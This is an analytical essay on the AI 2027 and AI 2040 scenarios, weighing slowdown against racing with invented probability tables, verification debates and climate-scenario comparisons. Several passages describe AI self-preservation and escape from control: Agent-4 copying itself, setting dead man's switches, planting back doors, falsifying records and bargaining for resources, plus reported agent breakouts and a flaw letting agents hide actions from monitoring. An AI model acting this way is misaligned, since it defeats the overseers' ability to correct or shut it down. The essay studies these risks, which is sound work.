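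Deciding early means deciding on weaker evidence. OpenBrain's committee had test results from a model that was already running, while the president in 2029 has to give up a lead over China mainly because of what AI might do later. Politicians rarely make that kind of sacrifice in advance, which is presumably why the scenario needs an unusually wise president.

The deal is also easier to undo than the vote to continue, though it can't be undone completely. Governments can lengthen a pause, restart training or destroy a data center, but they can't recall an algorithm once companies have published it. In the story, the countries therefore try to make progress depend on bigger computers instead of cleverer methods.

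In 2040, people in the story make a decision much like the committee's. They hand so much to the AIs that they could no longer shut them all down. Alexander explains that human leaders in both countries would still run day-to-day policy, while aligned AIs would control things such as nuclear weapons and would refuse to launch them for no reason. Plan A therefore still requires people to trust AIs irreversibly, but they do so thirteen years after the committee's vote and have had time to study the AIs first.

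### Would politicians do it?

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement found the scenario's politics much less developed than the rest. He argued that by 2028 it has politicians seeing AI as AI safety researchers do, as a race with China toward superintelligence, when most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues. He also asked why the government doesn't take over the companies, since it has the legal power, voters dislike the companies, and a takeover would be a simple campaign promise.

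The document answers part of this objection. Plan B merges the companies' projects under the president, and the document rejects it because of the risk of war and because it would concentrate power. But the reader's point was about what an ambitious politician would do, and showing that a takeover is unwise doesn't show that it's unlikely. The story assumes that America chooses well, so it can't be used to show that America would.

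Another reader, in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, doubted that a document so full of exotic ideas could persuade anyone in government. According to Alexander, the authors had already moved their thoughts about which auctions should allocate galaxies to an epilogue and a supplement, so as not to put off policymakers in Washington. Kokotajlo told Axios that "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to people who probably won't listen. Alexander describes the plan as a floor, so that when a politician proposes banning data centers or gutting safety rules, voters can ask whether she has thought as far ahead.

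This is a good defense of publishing the plan, but it doesn't help much with deciding what to ask for first. A plan that works only if a president makes every choice well may be a poor guide for a president who will get only some of them right. In *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), the group itself invites scenarios for plans that are less desirable but easier to carry out.

### Can the countries check, and will the race stop?

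*Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), a sympathetic response, describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal. Arms control depends on catching cheats. Large data centers are hard to hide because they need whole power plants. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so counting chips looks feasible. Alexander says the group expects inspectors to trace 98.5% of existing chips.

The remainder is still large. Hamamoto reports that 0.001% of the world's AI computing power in the story equals about 2,800 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so 1% equals about 2.8 million. The authors reply that a secret project of about this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the open projects would keep growing. But they admit that this is one of the shakier parts of the analysis, that team members had different intuitions, and that they remain substantially uncertain.

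Inspectors will also have to judge things they can't count, such as whether a company has shown that a stronger model it wants to train will be safe. American and Chinese experts may honestly disagree about that. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) criticizes the plan for having no procedure for such disputes short of the countries destroying each other's data centers, and asks whether they are supposed to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

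Kokotajlo gives a partial answer in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He expects hundreds of people in each government to stay in constant contact after signing a treaty, as American and Soviet staff did during the Second World War, when they coordinated their campaigns even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. That would settle many small disagreements. But the wartime allies had an enemy who was already attacking them, while officials in Plan A would disagree about whether there was any danger at all. The critic is right to ask for rules to handle that disagreement, because the deal needs them.

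Even a deal that works may not last. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties held for decades but expired in 2026, and that the Iran nuclear agreement barely lasted two years. He adds that chips and algorithms will keep improving until somebody can train a dangerous AI on university equipment, at which point inspection will stop working. He concludes that the countries have a decade or two to get what they need from the agreement.

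This is hard to reconcile with the plan's provision that the pause can continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment. The rules may allow an indefinite pause, but the authors' reasons for preferring Plan A to Plan S suggest that politics would not. They hope Plan A will interrupt the race for long enough that nobody needs to go back to it.

If the deal collapsed, the size of the stockpile would matter a great deal. Hamamoto's figures imply that the world's computing power grows from the equivalent of about 280 million H100s early in the deal to 60 billion by 2034, more than two hundred times as much. Plan A is therefore safer than racing from the start only if the governments destroy the new data centers, or at least believe that they would. Under Plan S, there would be much less computing power to destroy.

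The scenario's economics have attracted the most ridicule. American output grows by about 50% in 2032 alone, and a dividend for every American adult rises from $45,000 that year to about $1 million by 2035. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument weak and wonders about the policy recommendations partly based on it. The authors say they are unsure of the numbers. Slower growth would shrink the dividend without making a misaligned AI any safer. The objection is more serious if growth is slow because AI is weaker than the authors expect, since governments would then be giving up benefits to prevent a danger that was still far off. Alexander accepts this, writing that he is wrong about everything if AI brings only a few clever gadgets in the 2040s.

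Readers also have to work out which parts of the good ending the authors want. Under the plan, people outside the United States receive an average dividend of $1,200 in 2032, which the authors call "a concession to political reality" and don't consider fair. Alexander says the intelligence explosion starts soon after the 2040 handover only "for narrative flow", and that if the AIs need until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time. Readers of a normative scenario with a date in its title can easily assume that the date is part of the recommendation.

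### A smaller request

In the story, the deal with China comes before serious regulation at home. On 5 August, within a month of publication, the authors wrote that it might be better to begin with American regulation and then extend it to other countries. According to Hamamoto, they reasoned that Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models, so slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too. If that is right, the American government could take the first step without China's agreement.

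They suggest several ways to do it. The government could require companies to devote, say, 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety work that others can inspect. It could allow companies to automate their research only with models at least nine months old. Or it could pause improvements to the most capable models for a while, including models that companies use only internally. They admit they have worked these ideas out less thoroughly than Plan A.

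People at the AI companies have also called for a slower pace, though in letters and essays rather than paired scenarios. In late July more than a thousand employees of leading companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier".

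Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that, by some estimates, the leading companies use around half of their computing power for AI research, and that cutting this to about 10% would slow the race significantly. He also asked for much more transparency. Congress could pass both measures without waiting for China and repeal them if they turned out badly.

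## Does the outcome turn on one late decision?

In *AI 2027*, human survival seems to depend on how ten people vote in October 2027. Shell's planners usually made their scenarios diverge over something their client could not control. The AI Futures Project later moved the decision to a treaty in 2029, at a point in the scenario when people still do most AI research.

People disagree about how much the vote matters. Some think it decides the outcome. Others think choices made years earlier determine how much a vote to slow down can achieve. A third group expects no single major decision, only a long run of small ones that companies and governments can reverse. A few think slowing down so late would not save anybody. More than one of these views can be partly right, and a small calculation helps to distinguish them.

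### Separating the decision from luck

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that at the time of the vote nobody knows whether alignment will prove tractable, meaning that a determined effort could solve it fairly soon. The chance that it does is 0.3. The outcome then depends both on what the committee does and on how hard the problem turns out to be:

| Committee | Good outcome if alignment is tractable (chance 0.3) | Good outcome if alignment is hard (chance 0.7) | Overall chance of a good outcome |
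|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| Races | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.215 |

The overall chance of a good outcome after a vote to slow down is (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.41. The same calculation for racing gives 0.215. Voting to slow down therefore adds 19.5 percentage points, nearly doubling the chance.

A writer who turns this table into two stories can't write an ending that is 41% good, because in a story people either survive or they don't. If she wants the slowdown ending to go well, she makes alignment tractable and has the researchers succeed in time. A reader who compares this lucky slowdown (0.9) with the average race (0.215) will credit the vote with a gain of 0.685. But 0.49 of that is the difference between a lucky slowdown and an average one, which the committee did not control. Finished stories make the error worse, because one ends well and the other badly, and the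 vote seems to account for the entire difference.

*AI 2027* can make the outcome seem to depend on one late vote because it pairs a typical race with a slowdown chosen for its result. The vote gives OpenBrain's researchers a chance to look for a training method that works, but it doesn't ensure that one exists.

A fair comparison of slowing down and racing holds the difficulty of alignment fixed. If alignment is tractable, slowing down raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.6 to 0.9, a gain of 0.3. If it is hard, slowing down raises the chance from 0.05 to 0.2, a gain of 0.15. The average gain, weighted by how likely each case is, is again 0.195. Showing both choices at both levels of difficulty in fiction would take four stories. A scenario with only two endings, a slowdown that goes well and a race that goes badly, leaves out the slowdown that fails and the race that people survive.

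Watching real committees would not necessarily remove the problem. Suppose that committees vote to slow down 70% of the time when alignment is tractable, perhaps because their researchers have a promising plan, and only 30% of the time when it is hard. An observer of thousands of committees would see good outcomes after about 55% of slowdowns and 14% of races. That is a gap of about 41 points, but slowing down still raises the chance of a good outcome by only 19.5 points. If committees slowed down mainly when they were already in serious trouble, the observer would make the opposite mistake and conclude that slowing down hardly helps.

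### What would make racing the better choice

Slowing down beats racing in both columns of the table, so it ranks higher however likely alignment is to be tractable. It gains 15 points if alignment is certain to be hard and 30 if it is certain to be tractable. Optimists and pessimists about alignment should therefore vote the same way, but they don't, either in the story or outside it. People who want to race need an argument that doesn't depend on tractability, and theirs is that slowing down has its own dangers.

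Slowing down might bring a separate disaster, such as a war with China or a careless rival finishing first, that would spoil an otherwise good outcome. On the table's figures, racing becomes the better choice once the chance of such a disaster passes about 48%. A dictatorship run by the committee would count too, but racing could also leave a few people in control of a very powerful AI, so including this risk would lower the totals for both choices.

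Suppose instead that if alignment is tractable, the leading company would probably solve it even at full speed, so racing has a 0.9 chance of success. Slowing down in that case lets a careless rival catch up, which reduces the chance of success to 0.7. The figures for hard alignment stay the same. If the chance that alignment is tractable is 0.3, slowing down is still better, with an overall chance of success of 0.35 compared with 0.305 for racing. Above about 0.43, racing is better. Optimists and pessimists about alignment should then vote differently, which seems closer to the real dispute.

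The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made the case for racing in September 2026. He said that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. This is a strong reason to race if whoever builds the most powerful AI can also control it. But if alignment is hard, an American AI that nobody controls is about as bad as a Chinese one, and winning the race is worth very little. Bessent's argument therefore depends on optimism about alignment, though he framed it as a point about China.

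### What an earlier choice is worth

The calculation so far assumes that the committee meets. In *AI 2027* it meets only because researchers catch Agent-4 and somebody leaks their memo. Suppose the chance of reaching the vote is 0.5, and the company keeps racing if there is no vote. A campaign that raises by 0.1 the chance that the committee, if it meets, votes to slow down then adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.195, or about one percentage point, to the overall chance of a good outcome.

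By comparison, a research program that raises the chance of tractable alignment from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the chance of a good outcome by 0.07 after a slowdown and by 0.055 after a race. If the vote is equally likely to go either way, the average improvement is 0.0625. There is a one-half chance of reaching the vote, so these cases contribute about three percentage points. The research would also help if the vote never happened, because an easier problem benefits a company in a hurry too. Including those cases brings the total to nearly six points.

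This doesn't prove that everyone should work on alignment and ignore the committee, because nobody knows whether the two improvements would take the same effort. If raising tractability by ten points took thousands of researchers a decade, while a good briefing could shift the vote by as much, the briefing would be a better use of effort.

The answer also depends on who is asking. When a committee member casts the deciding vote, the committee is already meeting, so her choice makes the full 19.5-point difference. For her, the vote is probably the most important decision anyone has ever made. For a chip engineer or a student choosing a career in 2026, the vote is far off and they can influence it only slightly. Some of the disagreement about late decisions may come from people imagining themselves in different positions.

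How much the committee's vote to slow down can achieve also depends on earlier choices, such as whether anyone has prepared ways to check what other countries are doing. Suppose nobody has, and a slowdown therefore has only a 0.65 chance of success if alignment is tractable and 0.1 if it is hard. The overall chance that a slowdown succeeds then falls from 0.41 to 0.265, and voting for one adds five percentage points to the chance of success instead of 19.5.

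People in the industry have begun asking for that preparation. In the July letter, AI company employees, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for help building the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the government to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. It lists this under "option value", the benefit of being able to act later, whether or not one does.

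Asking a government to develop inspection equipment is also easier than asking it to agree to a treaty. Semafor compared *AI 2040*'s early agreement to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed, but a government can pay engineers to develop the equipment without its leaders doing that.

### If the slowdown comes too late

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the vote matters much less than the two endings suggest. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives his views rather than the institute's, he calls the race ending the only realistic path. He writes that the slowdown ending "contains a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He doesn't object to such endings and has written something similar himself, but he wants readers to know that this one is an exercise in hope.

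*AI 2027* says that Agent-4 has no reason to escape from its data center. Harms objects that Agent-4 will have read *AI 2027*, so it will know that a committee may shut it down. He expects it to copy itself elsewhere in advance and to set up dead man's switches that would trigger if its operators shut it down. After a scandal, it could campaign for recognition as a person, and he thinks several countries would gladly host it in return for its help.

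His other objections concern people. He expects the leading American companies to stay close together, with no OpenBrain months ahead of the rest, so a company that stopped would soon fall behind. If the United States and China both paused, enthusiasts would carry models to other countries and start again there. He concludes that "only a global moratorium seems likely to work", and he considers even that extremely hard. He also doubts that presidents would take misalignment as seriously as they do in the story. He thinks people who have spent their lives managing others will ask for better oversight, although they need a fundamentally different kind of mind.

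Yet Harms strongly favors slowing down and calls it urgent. He thinks that if people reached 2050 without handing the planet to AI or causing some other huge disaster, they would probably be safe. His position is consistent because he wants a wider and earlier slowdown than one company's emergency brake. A view like his could be represented in the table, using numbers that are not his, by a 0.02 chance that alignment is tractable and a 0.06 chance of success after slowing down if alignment is hard. Slowing down still beats racing with these numbers, but by less than two percentage points.

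His point about competitors is convincing, and the AI Futures Project itself gave OpenBrain close rivals in its 2026 follow-up. The strength of his point about escape depends on what Agent-4 can do, which Kokotajlo has discussed with another reader.

That reader asked why an AI as capable as Agent-4 would let a committee shut it down. Kokotajlo replied that he had considered the objection before publication and kept the story as it was. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but mediocre at office politics. The committee might also make its decision where Agent-4 couldn't see it, then cut off its shared memory before it could react. Trying to escape while people were already collecting evidence against it would be very risky. He added that Agent-4 talking its way out of trouble is roughly what happens in the race ending, so the objection counts against the plausibility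 of the slowdown ending.

The reader was not satisfied, because doing nothing was also risky for Agent-4 and it had quieter options. It could plant a back door in the company's network, let a competitor steal it, or help the committee members who wanted to continue. Cutting off its memory would take planning and testing, which would be hard to hide from an AI in charge of the company's computer security. Kokotajlo answered that none of this had happened in his group's exercises, though perhaps only because the players lacked imagination. He called the reader's argument the best objection the group had received so far.

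The concession matters because, if Agent-4 can sway the committee, the vote depends partly on Agent-4's political skill and is no longer simply a choice that people make. A weaker AI would then make a vote to slow down more likely, and would also make the slowdown more likely to succeed. This is the same problem as with the thousands of committees.

### An Agent-4 that prepares for the vote

In January 2026 Steven Veld and his co-authors took up the objection in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*. In their scenario, Agent-4 expects to be shut down and prepares for it. It helps run OpenBrain's computer security, so it can let Chinese hackers steal a full copy of the model and then hide the evidence. In China, the copy secretly joins forces with Deep-1, the leading Chinese model, which is also misaligned.

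When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and a competitor's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Agent-4 has already altered its records, and human experts find the results ambiguous. The White House decides it can't keep running an AI that is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to turn Agent-4 off.

In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, that would be the end of Agent-4. In this scenario, it survives abroad, publishes the files people need to run it, and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries begin using it. By December, an Iranian drone swarm has struck an American company's data center in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China are hinting at nuclear war. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over by force at only 10%, so they offer a deal. They receive three-quarters of the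 resources of space, Elara-3 holds the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies, and people keep the Earth.

The President makes the right decision about Agent-4, but it solves only part of the problem. It helps because the government moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elara-3, which is aligned, and this gives the government something to bargain with. The rest depends on choices made before and after the shutdown. The United States responds to the drone attack with restraint, which prevents the wider war the two AIs had hoped for. The countries can enforce the deal only because, as a footnote explains, people had already invested in ways to check AI chips.

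Besides making Agent-4 resist and bringing competitors closer, the scenario makes alignment slightly easier, the American government more competent and AIs more persuasive, so nobody can say how much of the different ending comes from the resistance. The ending also depends partly on luck. Veld says that the deal could plausibly have held or collapsed into a world war, that he can't tell which is more likely, and that he wrote the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to model.

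### Five openings and ten endings

A larger set of scenarios could separate the effects of decisions from those of luck better than a pair. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote five scenarios with two endings each in *The future of AI*.

Its researchers started with 25 factors and kept nine that could each be true or false, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether anyone knows a reliable way to align very capable systems. Nine yes-or-no questions allow 512 combinations. The team discarded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy and grouped the rest. Scenarios with similar beginnings share an opening, and they separate at a distinctive event:

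| Scenario | Endings | What divides them |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem | Whether a giant training run disappoints or succeeds |
| Big AI | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail | Whether American limits on freely downloadable models reach into other countries |
| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause | Whether researchers find a reliable way to align AI |
| Arms race | Hot war; Multipolar world | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it |
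| Take-off | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control | Whether the AIs are broadly on people's side or only seem to be |

A government makes the decisive choice in Big AI and in Arms race. In the other three scenarios, the ending depends on how the world turns out, and no one at the branching point could have chosen the better one. None of the ten endings depends on a single vote about slowing down.

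Together, Diplomacy and Take-off come close to filling all four cells of the earlier table:

| | Alignment proves tractable | Alignment stays hard |
|---|---|---|
| Governments slow AI down | Licensed utopia | Unstable pause |
| Companies race | The cognitive revolution | Loss of control |

In Diplomacy, an AI agent copies itself onto rented servers and steals about $140,000 through scams before anyone stops it. The scare leads the United States and China to restrict the release of more capable models. In Licensed utopia, researchers then learn to detect deception in AI systems and solve the rest of the alignment problem within about six months. In Unstable pause, the same agreement is in force but the breakthrough doesn't come, and by 2031 both governments are loosening the rules to gain an advantage. *AI 2027* doesn't include a failed slowdown like this one. The agreement contributes to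 the failure because outside researchers can no longer study the best models and have to test their ideas on older ones.

The four endings only roughly fit a division by whether AI development slows or races and whether the outcome is good or bad. In "Diplomacy", governments restrict only what companies release, and development continues privately. In "The cognitive revolution", people are healthy and rich but no longer really in charge, so not everyone would call it a good outcome. Still, together the endings show that slowing down sometimes fails and racing sometimes works, which is hard to show with only two.

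The set can't provide the numbers for the cells, because CFG decided against giving likelihoods. It also didn't always select scenarios by likelihood. The team left out futures with powerful, freely available models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Readers therefore can't infer how dangerous AI is from how many of the ten endings go badly. The set is also not fully independent of *AI 2027*, since Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts the team consulted.

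### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had paused training twice. In July its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources toward safety. In early September it released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Later that month a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models.

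The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. They succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's settings. OpenAI fixed the problems it had found, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

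OpenAI stopped, found real weaknesses and started again, without anyone having to choose between two futures for humanity. This is good evidence that small, reversible decisions matter. It also counts against some of what Harms expected. He predicted that people in power would learn to ignore ambiguous alarms and that basically only alignment researchers would care when agents tried to escape. He was writing about 2027, but OpenAI's leaders acted on such incidents twice in 2026. His doubts about governments have held up better, as Bessent's remarks show.

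The pauses are a much weaker guide to what a committee like OpenBrain's would do. In September OpenAI knew that a model had reached the internet and how it had got there, and engineers could correct the error. The committee in *AI 2027* has to act on a suspicion about a model's goals, which engineers can't fix by correcting a setting. OpenBrain would also lose far more by pausing, because at the speed it has reached by then, an 11-day pause would set it back by roughly a year and a half of progress.

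A company may agree to a pause that sets it back a little but refuse one that sets it back a lot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees a 50% chance that a company is cautious, meaning that it would slow down even if doing so set it back a lot. She expects a cautious company to pause after a minor incident 90% of the time and any other company to do so 80% of the time, since a short pause does the company little harm and looks responsible. After seeing two such pauses, she should raise her estimate that the company is cautious to only about 56%. A single pause that lost the company its lead would be much stronger evidence.

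OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, described weaknesses they had found in the company's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

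OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer. But Axios found that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they are in a race they can't safely slow on their own. It also quoted Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who accused the industry of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company can sincerely want to pause when it sees fit and still resist letting anyone else force it to. The committee in *AI 2027* can force a pause because government officials sit on it.

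The pauses may be more useful as practice than as evidence about anyone's intentions. Before restarting in October, OpenAI improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. In *AI 2027*, everything that follows the vote to slow down depends on OpenBrain being able to cut off Agent-4's shared memory before Agent-4 can respond. Engineers who have already stopped a large training run a few times, with weaker models and less at stake, are more likely to manage that than engineers trying it for the first time.

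## Does a policy-dependent branch argue for the policy?

A reader can agree that the committee's vote matters and still suspect that *AI 2027* arranges its endings to favor one side. The blogger Sergey made this complaint in *LessDoom*, which he posted the day after the scenario came out, though he broadly accepted its timelines and urged people to read it. As he described the endings, people who do what the authors think is right get abundance and democracy everywhere, and people who do what the authors think is wrong all die. He expected most readers to ignore the disclaimers and see "a serious policy endorsement".

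### The charge and the defense

Sergey's complaint takes up only a couple of paragraphs, but it contains an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. The writers choose where the story splits, what the options are and how each option turns out.
2. They give one option an ending in which people survive and the other an ending in which nearly everyone dies.
3. Anyone who believes both endings will want the option that leads to survival.
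4. A disclaimer changes neither ending, so people who read it will still want the same option.

If all this is true, publishing the two endings amounts to campaigning for a slowdown, even if the writers say otherwise. The website's designers also colored the race ending red and the slowdown ending green, which suggests a preference.

The defense of branching is that anyone who writes a forecast month by month will eventually reach a decision that could go either way, and must then guess what people will decide or describe what follows from each choice. Guessing isn't neutral either. If AI 2027 had included only the race ending, readers might have concluded that nobody could stop the race. Max Harms, in his response for MIRI, mentions people who worry that documents like AI 2027 could bring about the bad future they describe. He agrees that it is very important not to assume that countries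 must race or can't make binding agreements. But he thinks forecasters should generally tell the truth, and to him the race ending looks far more true than the slowdown.

A statement about consequences can also be true whatever the speaker wants. Suppose the engineer tells the river town's council that a flood wall would hold, and she owns shares in the company that would build it. The council should have someone else check her calculations, but her shares don't affect whether the wall would hold.

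Sometimes one choice is much better than the other. If a wall would save the town, an accurate pair of scenarios will look lopsided, and a writer who evened them up to seem fair would mislead the council. On this view, the huge difference between the two endings is one of the forecasters' findings, and it would be strange to hold it against them.

### How much the writers chose

AI 2027's writers chose where to split the story, as anyone who writes a scenario set does. AI 2027 could have split in November 2027, when the Chinese leader offers a treaty, or earlier, when OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its computer security. AI 2027 invites people to write other branches, which is a good answer to the suspicion that its writers were hiding something. The invitation is less help to someone who reads only the two endings, as most people presumably do.

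The choice of options matters more. In *AI 2027*, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. Officials also consider attacking Chinese data centers and negotiating a last-minute treaty, but the committee votes on neither. A slowdown by one company looks cautious compared with a race but reckless compared with a working treaty, and *AI 2040*, by the same group, treats it as reckless.

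A published rule for choosing scenarios makes such effects easier to spot but doesn't prevent them. CFG, the European think tank with ten endings, says it looked for factors that could change high-stakes decisions, such as where to invest billions or what to put in an international agreement, and wanted about ten scenarios to avoid overwhelming readers. It left out futures in which nobody misuses freely downloadable models on a large scale. A legislator considering limits on such models can therefore see what might happen if she doesn't act, but not what would be lost by imposing limits in a world that didn't need them. Someone with no opinion about downloadable models could have followed the same rule and left the same gap.

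The difference in outcome between two endings is the writers' invention unless they can point to something outside the story that produced it. In a drug trial stopped early because patients on the new drug are doing much better, the difference comes from the patients, so it is a finding. *AI 2027* has a possible outside source in its tabletop exercises. Harms says he is curious how the outcomes of those games were distributed and encourages Kokotajlo to compile statistics from his notes. If the players who slowed down mostly did better than those who raced, that would be some evidence, though much weaker than a drug trial's, because players act on what they already believe about AI.

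In *LessDoom*, Sergey makes the more specific complaint that the endings completely ignore the main drawback of slowing down, which is that Chinese companies become much more likely to win. This is an overstatement, because in the slowdown ending OpenBrain loses its lead, DeepCent catches up by December and China considers going to war. But he is right that one possibility is missing. China's AI is misaligned in both endings, so neither ending shows what happens if China finishes first with an AI that obeys it.

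A commenter on Sergey's post didn't think this omission was serious. As with Bessent's argument for racing, the winner's nationality matters only if the winning AI does what its makers want. The commenter thought it about as likely as not that China would do more harm with such an AI than the United States would. The commenter also doubted that a slowdown would let China win, because a country that slows down makes it easier for its rival to slow down too, and Chinese leaders seemed less keen on racing than Americans assume.

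The commenter's argument explains why writers who expect misalignment would not write an ending in which China wins. It doesn't help a reader who thinks alignment may be fairly easy. For her, a Chinese victory is the main risk of a slowdown, and she can't use the two endings to weigh it.

Sergey is right that the disclaimers don't change the endings, but the disclaimers apply mainly to what follows the vote and were never meant to hide a preference about the vote itself. Studying the text more closely can't show whether readers notice this distinction.

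### Persuading people and tilting the story

Calling a scenario advocacy can mean that its writers intended to persuade, or that it changed readers' minds, whether or not anyone intended it to. It can also mean that the writers picked assumptions that favor a policy, or simply that they said which policy they prefer.

A meteorologist forecasts that a hurricane will hit a city, and half the population leaves because of her forecast. She hoped people would leave, and she may even have told them to on television. None of this makes her map less accurate. But if she moved the storm's track 50 miles toward the city to make sure that people left, her map was false, whether or not anyone listened.

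In these terms, the *AI 2027* team certainly hoped to influence people. *AI 2027* says it wants to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". A footnote says that it doesn't mix prediction with recommendation in the hope that the prediction will fulfil itself, which makes sense because the team hopes that what it describes won't happen. *AI 2027* also states its preference about the vote openly. Its assumptions are more doubtful, because the team chose the slowdown's events for their result, and that tilts the comparison even though the team discloses it.

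A team can also openly advocate a policy without slanting its scenario much. *AI 2040* recommends a policy throughout, but it makes many claims that a skeptical engineer can check, whatever they think of the policy. For example, according to the summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the hardware that countries would need to start inspecting each other would cost less than $10 billion, and checks would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center.

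Only the choice of assumptions makes a scenario a worse guide to what would happen. Writers can bias a set of scenarios by accident, most easily by leaving the favored branch unchanged and altering what they compare it with. Climate researchers have argued about this for years.

### What a climate policy is compared with

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published forty scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions. None included new climate policy, so analysts could add a policy afterwards and see what it changed. But the scenarios differed on population, economic growth and technology, and by 2100 some had emissions several times as high as others. A policy that looked vital in a high-emissions scenario would therefore look almost unnecessary in a low-emissions one.

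The next set made comparisons harder because each of its four pathways came from a different team with its own assumptions about society. Researchers named the pathways after the extra heating each would cause by 2100, in watts per square meter, from RCP2.6, the lowest, to RCP8.5, the highest. RCP8.5 has about 12 billion people at the end of the century and RCP2.6 about 9 billion. Treating the difference between the two as the benefit of climate policy therefore also credits the policy with the effects of having about three billion fewer people.

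Researchers then separated assumptions about society from assumptions about policy. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research group, describes the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways as five trajectories for how societies might develop. Modelers combine each trajectory with several limits on global warming to form a grid, in which each row keeps the same society and changes only the climate policy. Some boxes are empty because modelers found no way to meet the limit, as with the strictest limits in the trajectory where countries turn against one another. A government can thus see the conditions in which its policy would fail, as well as those in which it would work.

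The loudest argument was over calling RCP8.5 "business as usual". Researchers had designed it as a high-emissions case, but scientists and journalists widely used that name for it, according to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium. In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely one, and argued that more realistic baselines make for better policy. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Mann (2020) accused Hausfather of understating the warming expected under business as usual. Mann said Hausfather had claimed it would probably be about 3°C, when the range usually cited is 3 to 5°C.

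Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, defended RCP8.5 as "neither problematic nor misleading". They had found that it matched the world's cumulative emissions well. That is a reasonable test of a pathway's early years, but a pathway that matches the past can still go wrong later. By the same test, some newer lower-emissions scenarios fit better than the newest high-emissions one.

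The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy for people to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought the change "just not very substantive". He is right about the physics, since a given amount of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whatever anyone calls the scenario, but the name matters a great deal to anyone judging a policy's value.

Suppose a policy would hold warming to 2°C. If the world would otherwise warm by 3°C, the policy prevents one degree of warming, but if it would otherwise warm by 5°C, the same policy prevents three. The difference in damage prevented is even larger, because economists often assume that damage grows with the square of the warming. On that assumption, the damage prevented is proportional to 9 minus 4 in the first case and 25 minus 4 in the second. The policy therefore looks more than four times as valuable in the second case,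 although the policy and the future in which governments adopt it are the same in both.

An analyst who uses the hotter reference case should also assign the policy a higher cost, because limiting warming to 2°C would require much deeper emissions cuts from a path toward 5°C than from one toward 3°C. If she counts the larger benefit but keeps the lower cost, both choices make the policy look better.

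The high-emissions case is still useful. An engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know how bad things could get, even if they probably won't get that bad. But it would be a mistake for a finance minister to treat that worst case as the expected one.

### The race as business as usual

Readers of *AI 2027* judge the slowdown ending against the race ending, so the race is their reference case. Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, still seemed to see the race that way in July 2026, when he told Axios, "We're currently on track for this really scary status quo."

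A committee member who believed the race ending would have a strong reason to vote for the slowdown without reading the slowdown ending. If racing is certain to kill everyone, slowing down is the better choice even if it fails nine times in ten, provided she thinks no failure would be worse than extinction. The lucky events in the slowdown ending make the vote look more valuable than it is, but it would be the right vote without them. A critic who disagrees with the advice should therefore focus mostly on the race ending.

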